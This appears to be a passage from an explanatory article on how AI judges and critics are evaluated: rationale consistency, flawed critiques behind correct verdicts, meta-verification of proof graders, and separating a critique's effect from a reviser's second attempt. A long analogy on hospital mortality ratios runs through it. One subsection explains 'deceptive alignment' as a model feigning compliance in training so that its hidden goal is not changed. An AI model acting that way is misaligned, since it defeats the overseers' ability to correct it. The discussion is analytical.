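Wang and colleagues tested 19 models from the preceding year. Models with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more of the experts' reasons, with large exceptions. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also came close to Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but fell well behind on reasons. Rationale consistency separated the strongest models better than accuracy did, because their accuracy scores were closer together.

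Even the best models reached only about 0.4. The ranking seems fairly stable. On a second set of 207 creative-writing cases, with different annotators, the models ranked similarly (a rank correlation of 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first. The choice of model for the matching step also made little difference. Models newer than these 19 are now available and may score higher.

Sound reasoning can still score below 1, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasoning is wrong. The matching instructions favour low scores when a match is doubtful. A model that gives five reasons can recover at most 5/7 of a seven-item checklist. The checklists also pool comments from several evaluators, so one careful person might not recover everything on them either. There is no comparison score from a human expert who saw the same responses and listed five reasons. Human critics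 in the study by Sun and colleagues covered only 61% of the reference statements. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.4, because the references came from GPT-4, but it suggests that the realistic maximum is well below 1.

### What "deceptive alignment" means here

Wang and colleagues call the pattern in o3-mini "deceptive alignment", meaning that a model predicts the right label for the wrong reasons. They cite Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2019 used the term much more narrowly, for a model that has its own goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves as its trainers want so that they won't change that goal.

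Rationale consistency cannot detect whether a model has a hidden goal or is trying to mislead anyone. A score of 0 out of 4 means only that the model's stated reasons didn't match the expert's. A model with no such goal or intent that has learned that people tend to prefer tidy formatting would get the same score.

Even the phrase "the wrong reasons" is a little stronger than the measurement supports. Some unmatched reasons are true and relevant but absent from the checklist, and the reasons a model writes down may differ from whatever led to its verdict. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could name the flaw, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. Such a judge could reach a verdict on good grounds and explain it badly. Its low score for rationale consistency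 would correctly show that its critique is a poor guide for a reviser, but wouldn't show that it reached the verdict by luck.

Two judges can reach the same verdicts as experts equally often even when one gives far fewer of the experts' reasons, so a test that scores only verdicts won't show the difference.

### How often a right verdict has a flawed critique

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, published by another Alibaba team in January 2026, also used HelpSteer3 and checked the critiques behind correct verdicts. A rule checked each verdict against the human preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each critique with the human one. The share of flawed critiques was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44.24% for RM-R1, a generative reward model with 7 billion parameters.

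These appear to be percentages of the correct verdicts, not of all verdicts. The passage that gives the figures is ambiguous, but the paper's introduction refers to a portion "of correct preference predictions", and a later analysis expresses the quantity as P(process = 0 | outcome = 1), the probability of a flawed critique given a correct verdict. This matters when combining the figures with accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts on HelpSteer3 were correct 82% of the time. If 26% of those correct verdicts had flawed critiques, then about 21% of all its verdicts were correct with a flawed critique, and about 61% were correct with a sound one.

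A critique counts as "flawed" if it is false, or if it makes a true but minor point and misses the main fault. In one example of a false critique, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge says that both responses are factually correct and prefers the better-organised one. The human critic prefers the same response, but because the other contains historical errors.

The study detects both kinds of flawed critique by comparing the judge's critique with the human one, so a critique can also count as flawed because it differs in emphasis. In the version used in training, a model counts the "key arguments" in each critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own, and calculates F1. The judge's critique passes if F1 is above 0.5. If the human critic found a fatal error, only that error counts on the human side. A judge's critique that names the fatal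 error and adds two other key arguments then has a recall of 1, a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of exactly 0.5, so it fails even if all three arguments are true.

The percentages are therefore better read as rates of disagreement with human critics than of false reasoning. But they are in the same range as RealCritic's result, in which graduate students examined the critiques directly and rated almost a third of those with correct verdicts as poor.

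### Why a verdict is easy to guess

The study's explanation is that a judge choosing between two responses can be right by luck, while someone solving a mathematics problem rarely can.

Suppose a judge finds the real difference between two responses in 60% of cases and picks at random in the other 40%. Half of the random picks are correct, so the judge is correct in 60 + 20 = 80% of cases. A quarter of its correct verdicts (20 ÷ 80) are not based on a sound reason.

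Now suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and guesses the rest. A guess is right once in a thousand times. The model is right in 60 + 0.04 = 60.04% of cases, and only 0.07% of its right answers are lucky. In general, if k is the share of cases solved properly and n is the number of equally likely answers,

share of right answers that are lucky = ((1 − k) ÷ n) ÷ (k + (1 − k) ÷ n).

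With k = 0.6, the share is 25% for two possible answers, 14% for four and 6% for ten. Developers who train models on mathematics problems often remove true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, or rewrite them so the model must supply the answer. A judge's task is harder to change because its purpose is to choose between two responses.

The study's figures allow a rough test of this explanation. The study found that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. If they always did, the published figures are enough to calculate how often each judge's verdict was right when its critique was flawed.

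| Judge | Right verdicts | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Accuracy when the critique was flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 26% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 34% | 58% |
| RM-R1 (7B) | 65% | 44% | 45% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, 21% of all judgments were right but had a flawed critique, and 18% were wrong, which gives 21 ÷ (21 + 18), or about 54%. All three results in the last column are fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

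This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A critique that argues for the wrong response will rarely match the human one, so the method itself puts nearly all wrong verdicts in the flawed group and lowers the accuracy there. Judges may also use cues that predict the right verdict somewhat better than chance. If people tend to prefer the longer response, a judge that picks by length will be right more than half the time without having a good reason in any particular case.

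### Checking reasons without a human reference

Expert critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets record only which response people chose. A meta-judge can instead check the reasons directly against the response. This is most practical where a reason can be shown to be true or false, as in a mathematical proof.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used this approach to train a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scores 0. At first, the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's:

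reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

The reward did not depend on the faults the verifier listed. If a proof deserved 0 because its induction step failed, a verifier that reported a nonexistent error in the opening line and gave the proof 0 would receive full reward. The step-5 critique of the pencil problem is the same kind of case.

The solution was *meta-verification*. A second model, the meta-verifier, reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis. It checks whether the analysis describes the proof accurately, whether each reported fault exists, and whether the faults justify the score. It doesn't have to solve the problem or grade the proof. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses under the same rules, and the meta-verifier was trained to predict their ratings.

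| What the analysis contains | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reported faults, none of them real | 0 |
| Some real faults and some that are not | 0.5 |
| Only real faults, but with inaccurate wording or a score that doesn't fit them | 0.5 |
| Only real faults, accurately described, with a fitting score | 1 |
| No reported faults and a score of 1 | 1, even if the proof is wrong |

The last row follows from the division of labour. The meta-verifier checks only whether the reported faults are real, not whether the verifier missed any. A verifier that misses a fatal error will score the proof too high and lose reward for that separately. Checking a reported fault is also easier than searching a whole proof for one. In the pencil problem, a checker who is told that step 3 is wrong needs to do only one subtraction.

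Shao and colleagues then made the verifier's reward depend on the meta-verifier's rating as well as on the score. On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. Testing only the scores would not have shown this improvement. But the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the same meta-verifier, so some of the gain may reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

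Recall has to come from another source, such as repeated analysis. To label new proofs without experts, the researchers had the verifier analyse each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported faults, they ran several meta-verifications on it and counted it as valid if most of them confirmed its findings. They labelled a proof with the lowest score that any analysis had assigned if enough valid analyses gave that score. If the checks confirmed no faults in any analysis, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

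Repeating the analysis helps because only a few attempts need to catch an error. If one analysis has a 30% chance of finding an error, the chance that at least one of eight finds it is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. This assumes the analyses fail independently, but analyses by the same model probably miss some of the same errors, and more attempts won't help if the model cannot recognise a certain kind of error. In practice, the labels agreed well enough with expert judgment to replace human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

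Outside mathematics, a checker often needs more guidance. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) gives the checker the correct choice between two answers but no expert reasons. A judge's explanation passes if it names a specific and substantive strength of the better answer or fault in the worse one. It fails if it is generic, such as "Answer A is more complete", or mentions only surface features such as formatting. The test covers only explanations of correct verdicts. o3-mini's remarks about emoji and labels would probably fail this test, and a sound objection could pass even if it were missing from an expert's checklist.

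*Solver to System* (2026) applies a similar check to models that inspect code for scientific simulations. A stronger model examined 488 explanations from cases where the inspecting model had correctly called the code invalid, to see whether it had identified the real defect. A human expert reviewed 20 of them, including ten from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All ten of Gemini's verdicts were right, but the expert found an incorrect claim in four of its explanations, and the checking model found incorrect claims in six of the ten. Deciding how far to trust such checkers is a separate problem, and it is harder when the reasons concern taste or emphasis than when they concern a line of code.

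## How hospital death rates are adjusted for sicker patients

A hospital that takes the most seriously ill people in a region may have a higher death rate than its neighbours even if it treats patients better, just as a weak reviser can make a good critic look bad. Health statisticians try to correct for this with *risk adjustment*. They estimate how many of a hospital's patients would have died at the average death rate for similar patients, and compare this with the number who did die.

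### From each patient's risk to a single ratio

The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect records from many hospitals. For each patient, they give facts such as age, sex, diagnosis and other illnesses, and whether the patient died within a set period, often 30 days.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts a patient's risk of death from those facts.
3. Add up the predicted risks of all the patients at one hospital. The sum is the hospital's number of *expected deaths*.
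4. Divide the observed deaths by the expected deaths and multiply by 100.

The result is the *standardised mortality ratio*:

ratio = 100 × observed deaths ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i. A ratio of 100 means that as many patients died as the model predicted, and 120 means that 20% more did.

The model in step 2 is usually a logistic regression, which works with odds (the risk of death divided by the chance of survival). Each risk factor multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Würdemann, Elfrink and colleagues (2022), in *Development of a data-driven case-mix adjustment model for comparison of hospital performance*, fitted such a model to the records of 39,374 Dutch patients with hip fractures. Being male multiplied the odds of death within 30 days by 2.00, needing help with daily activities by 2.27, and having a serious general illness by 2.64. If a woman with neither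 of the last two factors has a 2% risk (odds of about 0.02), a man who has both and is otherwise like her has odds of about 0.24, or a 20% risk.

The model should include only facts about patients that the hospital's care could not have changed. If it counted an infection caught on the ward as a risk factor, the infection would raise the expected deaths, and the ratio would understate the harm.

In an invented example, two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. The model gives low-risk patients a 2% risk of death and high-risk patients a 12% risk.

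| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 800 | 200 |
| High-risk patients | 200 | 800 |
| Observed deaths | 50 | 90 |
| Death rate | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Expected deaths | 16 + 24 = 40 | 4 + 96 = 100 |
| Standardised mortality ratio | 125 | 90 |

Hospital A has a lower death rate than Hospital B. But more of Hospital A's patients died than the model predicted, and fewer of Hospital B's did, so Hospital B ranks better after adjustment.

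Even so, the two ratios are not strictly comparable, because each compares a hospital with the average for its own mix of patients. Suppose both hospitals lose 3% of low-risk patients, where the average is 2%, and 12% of high-risk patients, which is average. Hospital A then has 48 deaths against 40 expected, a ratio of 120, and Hospital B has 102 against 100, a ratio of 102. Hospital A looks worse only because it has more low-risk patients, whose death rate is above average at both hospitals. *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios* describes the same effect in units for very premature babies. The bias tended to be small between units with similar patients, but some apparently well-matched pairs still differed by more than 20%.

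NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* calls it inappropriate to use England's official ratio to rank trusts, the organisations that run one or more hospitals. The indicator instead sorts them into three bands. NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) covers 118 trusts and about 282,000 deaths, in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, for the year to March 2026. Eleven trusts had more deaths than expected, eight had fewer, and 99 were within the expected range.

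### How much depends on the adjustment

The Dutch hospitals had very different patients, with the share aged 80 or over ranging from 26% to 72%. Before adjustment, nine of the 64 hospitals had significantly more deaths within 30 days than expected. After adjustment, eight did, but only three of them were among the original nine. Comparing only the number of outliers would therefore miss most of the change.

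A hospital's adjusted death rate also depends on the method used. Shahian, Wolf and colleagues (2010), in *Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates*, gave four commercial vendors identical data on 2.5 million discharges from Massachusetts hospitals, and each vendor applied its own adjustment. The vendors had different rules for excluding patients, so one method used 95% of the discharges and another only 28%. Their predictions for individual patients also differed, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.70. In 2006, one method classed 28 hospitals as having higher mortality than expected, but at least one other method classed 12 of them as having lower mortality than expected.

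According to Harvard Medical School, the researchers had no objective measure of hospital quality, so they could not tell which of the four methods was right. They told the state that they could not recommend any of them. Close agreement among the methods would have been some evidence that they measured something real, though all four could still have shared the same bias.

Revising a single method can also change many hospitals' ratings. Telstra Health UK, which publishes another English mortality ratio, says in a sponsored article that its latest revision changed the performance band of nearly a third of trusts for 2022–23. The revision added a measure of frailty, replaced the index of other illnesses and stopped adjusting for palliative care.

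Adding clinical data to a risk model doesn't always change how hospitals compare. Colais, Di Martino and colleagues (2014), in *Using clinical variables and drug prescription data to control for confounding*, studied 7,613 heart-attack cases in the Italian region of Lazio. They added blood pressure on arrival and recent prescriptions to a model that had used only hospital discharge records. The chance that the model gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived rose from 76% to 80%, but the hospitals' adjusted death rates hardly changed. Even an important risk factor can make no difference to a comparison of hospitals if similar shares of each hospital's patients have it. Colais and colleagues therefore cautioned that their result might not hold where hospitals' patients differ more.

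### Treating the remaining difference as quality

Adjustment accounts only for differences between patients that appear in the records. The *case-mix adjustment fallacy* is to assume that any remaining difference between hospitals' death rates must come from the quality of care.

Suppose the records show that a patient had a heart attack but not how severe it was. Mild attacks kill 4% of patients and severe ones 20%. Nationally a quarter of attacks are severe, so the model gives every patient the average risk of 8%. Two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients, and their care is equally good.

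| | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|
| Mild attacks | 850 | 600 |
| Severe attacks | 150 | 400 |
| Observed deaths | 34 + 30 = 64 | 24 + 80 = 104 |
| Expected deaths | 80 | 80 |
| Standardised mortality ratio | 80 | 130 |

The whole gap between 80 and 130 comes from information missing from the model. Hospital-wide ratios can have this error because they rely on administrative records, which usually list a diagnosis without its severity. Other differences can remain after adjustment. For example, if dying patients in one area can move to a hospice, fewer of them will die in the local hospital.

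This is why NHS England says its indicator "is not a measure of quality of care". It describes a high ratio as a "smoke alarm" that should prompt investigation, and adds that a normal or low ratio doesn't show that care is good.

The ratio rises if observed deaths rise or expected deaths fall, so an investigation can start by looking at each number separately. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) plots the two separately for an English trust whose ratio rose from 99 to 118 in a year.

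### When a risk factor means different things in different hospitals

Imperfect adjustment isn't always better than none, though statisticians often defend it on that ground. Adjustment models are built on the assumption that a recorded factor carries the same risk at every hospital. If it doesn't, adjustment can make a fair comparison unfair, a problem known as the *constant risk fallacy*.

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of two hospitals with identical patients and care. Each has 1,500 deaths among 7,000 patients, who are spread evenly over seven levels of illness beyond their main diagnosis. One hospital records these additional illnesses correctly, but the other misses many of them, so its patients look healthier than they are.

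| Level of other illness | Risk of death | Patients as correctly recorded | Patients as under-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,283 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,483 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | | 1,500 | 743 |
| Standardised mortality ratio | | 100 | 202 |

The unadjusted comparison, with 1,500 deaths at each hospital, was fair, but adjustment makes the hospital with poor records seem to have twice the mortality of the other.

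The fallacy can occur even when every record is accurate. Patients who arrive as emergencies are usually very ill, so models assign them a high risk of death. Suppose that risk averages 10%, and a hospital admits 1,000 seriously ill emergency patients, of whom 100 die. Its ratio is 100. If the hospital also admits 250 emergency patients with minor injuries and sends them home the same day, the number of expected deaths rises by 25, but none of these patients die. The ratio falls to 80, although nobody's care has changed.

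Mohammed and colleagues looked for both problems in four hospitals in the English West Midlands, whose published ratios ranged from 88 to 143. The hospital with the lowest ratio recorded the most other illness among its patients, but neither their death rate nor their length of stay suggested that they were sicker. That hospital also had the largest share of same-day emergency admissions in two of the three years, reaching 20.4%, while the hospital with the highest ratio had the smallest share in all three, at 10.4% to 12.9%. Same-day emergency patients died less than half as often as those who stayed longer.

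One simple test of a risk factor is whether its recorded value would stay the same if the patient went to a different hospital. Age and sex pass, but a count of other illnesses fails because it depends on how thoroughly staff fill in the records. Emergency admission also fails, because hospitals have different rules about whom to admit. A statistical check can also show whether a factor predicts death more strongly in some hospitals than in others, but someone then has to investigate whether the cause is recording, admission policy or a real difference in care.

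A likely example is osteoporosis in the Dutch hip-fracture model, where a recorded diagnosis seemed to lower the odds of death by 19%. The share of patients with this diagnosis ranged from none at one hospital to 57% at another, probably because hospitals differed more in how they recorded osteoporosis than in how many of their patients had it. Würdemann and colleagues suspected that hospitals with better records also gave better care. If so, the model makes those hospitals look worse than they are, because it attributes their patients' survival to osteoporosis and predicts fewer deaths.

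Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), who produced the ratio for the English hospitals, disputed how much poor recording matters. In *Monitoring mortality*, they agreed that it affects the ratios but called the example of 100 against 202 extreme and artificial, and argued that the important question was how large the effect is in practice. They have a point about the example, since few hospitals can miss half of their patients' risk. Leaving other illnesses out of the model changes the ratio by more than five points in only 16% of trusts. But that figure doesn't cover emergency admission, for which Mohammed and colleagues found much larger inconsistencies.

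Emergencies are still a problem. NHS England notes that some trusts now report same-day emergency care in a separate dataset that the indicator doesn't use. Removing these mostly low-risk patients may raise a trust's ratio. Hospitals can also change how they record data to get a better score.

### Chance

Even a perfect model would leave differences due to luck. The number of deaths at a hospital varies from year to year by roughly the square root of the number expected. Hospital A in the first example had 50 deaths against 40 expected. If its care were exactly average, it would have between about 28 and 52 deaths in 95 years out of 100, so 50 could be due to chance. With ten times as many patients and the same ratio of 125, it would have 500 deaths against a normal range of about 362 to 438, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

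Small hospitals therefore tend to appear at both ends of any ranking by death rate. The smallest hospital in the Dutch study had 20 patients and no deaths. At the national death rate of 7%, a hospital with 20 patients has a 23% chance of having no deaths (0.93²⁰).

A common correction for chance is to pull each hospital's rate towards the overall average, and to pull harder when the hospital has few patients. Rodriguez-Lopez, Merlo and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*, did this for 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals. The raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%, a fivefold difference. The correction narrowed the range to 6.3% to 12.2%, a twofold difference. Further adjustment for the patients' risks gave a range of 3.4% to 7.5%. These rates are lower mainly because they describe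 a patient of average risk, and the highest is still about twice the lowest. Most of the fivefold difference therefore came from chance rather than patient mix.

### Most deaths are not avoidable

Most people who die in hospital would have died under any care. If avoidable deaths are a small part of the total, a hospital could have many more of them than average without much effect on its ratio. A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't solve this problem.

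Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, compared the ratios with direct judgments of care. They chose 34 English trusts from across the range of ratios and took 100 deaths at random from each. Experienced doctors read the case records, looked for problems in care that had contributed to the death, and judged whether the death was more likely than not to have been avoidable. They judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths (3.6%) met that standard, including only four that they rated "definitely avoidable".

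A ten-point rise in a trust's ratio, for example from 105 to 115, was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of its deaths that were avoidable. The increase was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). The official indicator gave the same estimate.

The 0.3-point rise in the share of deaths that were avoidable is much smaller than it would be if avoidable deaths explained the higher ratios. Suppose a trust has 105 deaths for every 100 expected, about four of them avoidable. If ten more avoidable deaths raised its ratio to 115, about 14 of its 115 deaths, or 12%, would be avoidable, a rise of about eight points. The doctors agreed with one another only moderately and surely missed some avoidable deaths, but even if they had missed half, they would have seen a rise of about four points. Most of the extra deaths at trusts with high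 ratios must therefore have some other explanation, such as sicker patients or different recording.

Hogan and colleagues concluded that neither ratio was a useful guide to a trust's quality. Unlike NHS England, they argued that nobody should use the ratios even as a smoke alarm until research shows that they work as one.

### How much a ratio could reveal at best

Girling, Hofer and colleagues (2012), in *Case-mix adjusted hospital mortality is a poor proxy for preventable mortality*, approached the question mathematically. They asked how much of the variation in mortality ratios could come from preventable deaths, given four quantities:

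- ξ, the share of deaths that are preventable
- c_V, how much the preventable death rate varies between hospitals (its standard deviation divided by its mean)
- c_M, the same measure for the total death rate
- R², the share of the variation in total death rates that risk adjustment explains.

The limit is

share of variation due to preventable deaths ≤ (ξ × c_V)² ÷ ((1 − R²) × c_M²).

The numerator is the variation in preventable deaths, and the denominator is all the variation that remains after adjustment. Girling and colleagues took the values ξ = 6%, c_V = 0.4, c_M = 0.2 and R² = 0.8 from earlier research.

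For example, suppose hospitals average 50 deaths per 1,000 patients. The standard deviation is 20% of that, or 10, so the variance is 100. Adjustment explains 80 of this and leaves 20. Preventable deaths average 3 per 1,000, with a standard deviation of 1.2 and a variance of 1.44, so they could account for at most 7% of the remaining variance. Under a slightly different assumption the limit is 8%, which means at least 92% of the variation in the adjusted ratios would have nothing to do with preventable deaths.

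Such a ratio is a poor way to identify hospitals with many preventable deaths. If the hospitals with the highest 2.5% of ratios received warnings, at most 9% of them would also be among the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. At least 91% of the warnings would therefore be false, counting those given to hospitals that only just miss the worst 2.5%, and at least 91% of the worst hospitals would receive no warning. If both measures follow a bell curve, the hospitals with warnings would have up to about 3.8 preventable deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with an average of 3. A warning therefore gives some information about a group of hospitals but very little about any one of them.

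The formula squares the share of deaths that are preventable, so this share has a large effect on the limit. If 15% of deaths were preventable, the limit would be 45%, and about 30% of the warnings would be correct. Reviews of patient records suggest the share is much lower. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, a Canadian study, classed 8.4% of deaths as possibly preventable and estimated that better care would have prevented only some of them. If the share is 3.6%, as Hogan and colleagues found, the limit falls below 3%.

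More of the warnings would also be right if hospitals differed more in their preventable deaths than the model assumes. For 30% to be right with ξ at 6%, the worst of 20 typical hospitals would need a preventable death rate more than 15 times that of the best, which Girling and colleagues thought implausible.

The same reasoning applies to critics. If a reviser would get most questions right, or most wrong, regardless of the critique, its accuracy after revision mainly depends on things other than the critique.

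### Ratios for single conditions

Few of these critics reject mortality ratios altogether. Hogan and colleagues would keep them for groups of patients in which death is common, such as those in intensive care or having high-risk surgery, if good clinical data are available for the adjustment. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) likewise suggested limiting them to conditions and procedures where mortality is clearly linked to quality. Coronary bypass surgery is a common example.

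The formula gives one reason to expect better results from a ratio for one department. Girling and colleagues noted that a much larger share of some deaths, such as those after planned surgery, is preventable. Such a ratio also avoids averaging the department's results with those of others, which can hide a bad unit inside a good hospital. But deaths after planned surgery are rare. A unit that does 200 operations a year with a 1% risk would average two deaths. If poor care doubled the risk, it would average four, which an average unit could easily have by chance. These ratios are best suited to conditions in which many patients die and much of the difference in death rates comes from care.

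Clinical data can also make the adjustment harder to distort. Two hospitals may diagnose the same unconscious patient differently, but their laboratories should get nearly the same result from the same blood. In *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours*, Mohammed, Rudge and colleagues (2013) predicted deaths among emergency patients at one English hospital from age, blood tests and vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. When a patient who died was paired with one who survived, their model gave the higher risk to the one who died 85% of the time. However, the model can't be used for the roughly 30% of emergency admissions that lacked the necessary measurements.

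A ratio limited to a single condition may still not separate good hospitals from bad. Heart attacks have a fairly high death rate, yet in the Swedish study the hospital accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in patients' underlying risk of death, while age and previous illnesses accounted for 34%. Rodriguez-Lopez and colleagues concluded that Swedish hospitals were performing equally well.

That may be true, but small differences in risk can still matter to patients. By the study's own estimate of how much hospitals vary, a hospital one standard deviation worse than average would have a death rate of about 9.4% instead of 8%. The median hospital treated 636 patients in three years, so this would mean about 60 deaths instead of 51. An average hospital of that size could have 37 to 64 deaths by chance, so the worse hospital's mortality ratio would probably not reveal the nine additional deaths.

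## Separating a critique's effect from the reviser's ability

Someone testing a critic can directly measure how well the reviser does without the critique, by giving the same reviser the same response alone. Hospital statisticians have to estimate their equivalent baseline, which is how many of a hospital's patients would have died under average care.

### What moves the score besides the critique

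At least five other things affect how well a revised response scores:

- The difficulty of the task. On an easy problem, most revisions will be right whatever the critique says.
- The quality of the first response. A nearly correct solution may need only one repair, and a perfect one can only get worse.
- The reviser's ability.
- The second attempt. A model may improve a draft simply because someone asked it to try again.
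- Chance. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same reviser with the same critique can be right once and wrong the next time.

When critics are judged by outcomes, even a perfect critic can look good or bad depending on which model does the revising. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the critic with a program whose feedback is always true and complete. In one task, a text must have an exact number of words and keep certain phrases, and the program lists every remaining fault after each draft. Starting from the same drafts, with up to eight revisions each, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 76.2% of cases and GLM-4 9B, a model of similar size, in 12.9%. In six such comparisons, Llama's lead over other revisers ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points.

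### Defining the effect

The effect of a critique is the expected score after a revision with it, minus the expected score after a revision without one:

effect(c) = E[ S(revision with critique c) ] − E[ S(revision with no critique) ]

S is the score and E is the average over many revisions. The task, the first response and the reviser are the same in both terms. On average, the revision gain then has two parts:

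revision gain = effect of the critique + benefit of a second attempt

The benefit of a second attempt is the expected score without a critique minus the score of the first response.

In the pencil problem, the critique that wrongly rejected step 5 had a revision gain of 1 with a strong reviser. If that reviser also reaches the right answer every time without a critique, the step-5 critique and the sound step-3 critique both have an effect of 0. Their effects would differ with a weaker reviser. Suppose a weaker reviser is right 30% of the time without a critique, 90% with the step-3 critique and 10% with the step-5 critique. The effects are then +0.6 and −0.2. The step-5 critique still has a positive average revision gain of 0.1, although the reviser would have done better without it.

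### Four revisions of the same drafts

Kim and colleagues measured these quantities on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks graded by a model. Qwen3-8B wrote first responses that scored an average of 72.33 out of 100, then revised each one under four conditions. In the first, it received no critique, only a request to improve the response. In the second, it received the same generic critique every time, which asked for better correctness, clarity and relevance. In the third, it received a shuffled critique, which the trained critic had written about a different response. In the fourth, it received a matched critique, which the same critic had written about the response being revised.

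| Feedback | Score after revision | Revision gain | Lead of the matched critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| Generic | 73.34 | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| Shuffled | 72.88 | 0.55 | 2.23 |
| Matched | 75.11 | 2.78 | – |

The effect of the matched critique is therefore 2.78 − 0.97 = 1.81 points, or 65% of the raw gain. The reviser would have achieved the other 35% alone. Using the generic critique as the baseline gives almost the same share, 64%.

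The shuffled critique gives a higher share, 80%, but this probably overstates what the matched critique added, since advice about another text may have done some harm. The shuffled condition is still useful because its critiques have the same style and typical length as the matched ones, so the gain can't come merely from having a detailed critique in the prompt.

Subtracting the gain from a second attempt alone also changes how two critics compare. The revision gain was 1.49 with critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model without special training as a critic, and 2.78 with critiques from the trained critic, or 1.9 times as large. Subtracting the 0.97 that comes from the second attempt leaves 0.52 and 1.81, a ratio of 3.5. The gap between the critics stays the same, but most of the untrained critic's apparent benefit disappears.

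### What to compare a critique with

Other experiments also found that a critique helps more than a second attempt alone. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested five tasks: planning meetings, summarising news, solving logic puzzles, speeding up programs and filling in a missing sentence of a story. They compared revision without a critique to revision with one from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, while varying the size of either the reviser or the model that wrote the first response. Averaged over those sizes, the critiques raised scores by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the task. They didn't test generic or shuffled critiques, so part of the gain could come from receiving any feedback at all.

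When Qwen3-32B wrote both the first response and the critique, revisions scored lower than the first responses in 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size. Yang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the smallest reviser had made the response worse, and judged that 41 of the critiques were not misleading. The reviser had changed correct parts of the response while trying to apply those critiques. A drop in score after a critique is therefore poor evidence that the critique was wrong.

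For agents, which work through a task in many steps, a second attempt can mean starting again. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt tasks on a simulated shopping site and in a simulated science laboratory, then make eight new attempts at each task with critiques and eight without. At three stages of training, the average score rose by 2.82 to 7.54 points with critiques and by 0.23 to 0.81 without them. The attempts without critiques are further samples from the same agent and should gain nothing on average, so their small gains give a rough idea of the noise.

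By that comparison, the critiques added between 2.5 and 7.3 points. But the critic had seen the official score of the first attempt, and the agent working without a critique had not, so some of the effect may come from the score rather than the critic's analysis. A third set of attempts, in which the agent received only the score, would separate the two.

Whether a model revises or starts again can determine the result. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied three small coding models on 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition allowed four more attempts.

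| What the model saw | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The task only | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic feedback | 11 |
| Its failed program and facts from running the tests | 26 |

The models solved 15 more cases when given the facts than when given generic feedback, but no more than when they started afresh. The facts seem to have mainly offset the harm of showing these models their own failed programs. The numbers are too small to establish that giving the facts and starting afresh work equally well, and larger models may make better use of the facts. But a developer deciding whether to pay for a critic should know what a fresh attempt would achieve.

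Removing a critique can also change the effect of the rest of the prompt. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper, a student model learns by rewriting its answers with the help of a critique and the reference answer. Removing the critique but keeping the reference answer lowered the student's later average accuracy by 5.90 points, while replacing both with generic feedback lowered it by only 1.46. This is probably because a student given the answer alone learns to state it without working it out. The 5.90-point drop therefore includes the harm from showing the answer alone as well as the loss of the critique.

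### Relevant and irrelevant critiques in training data

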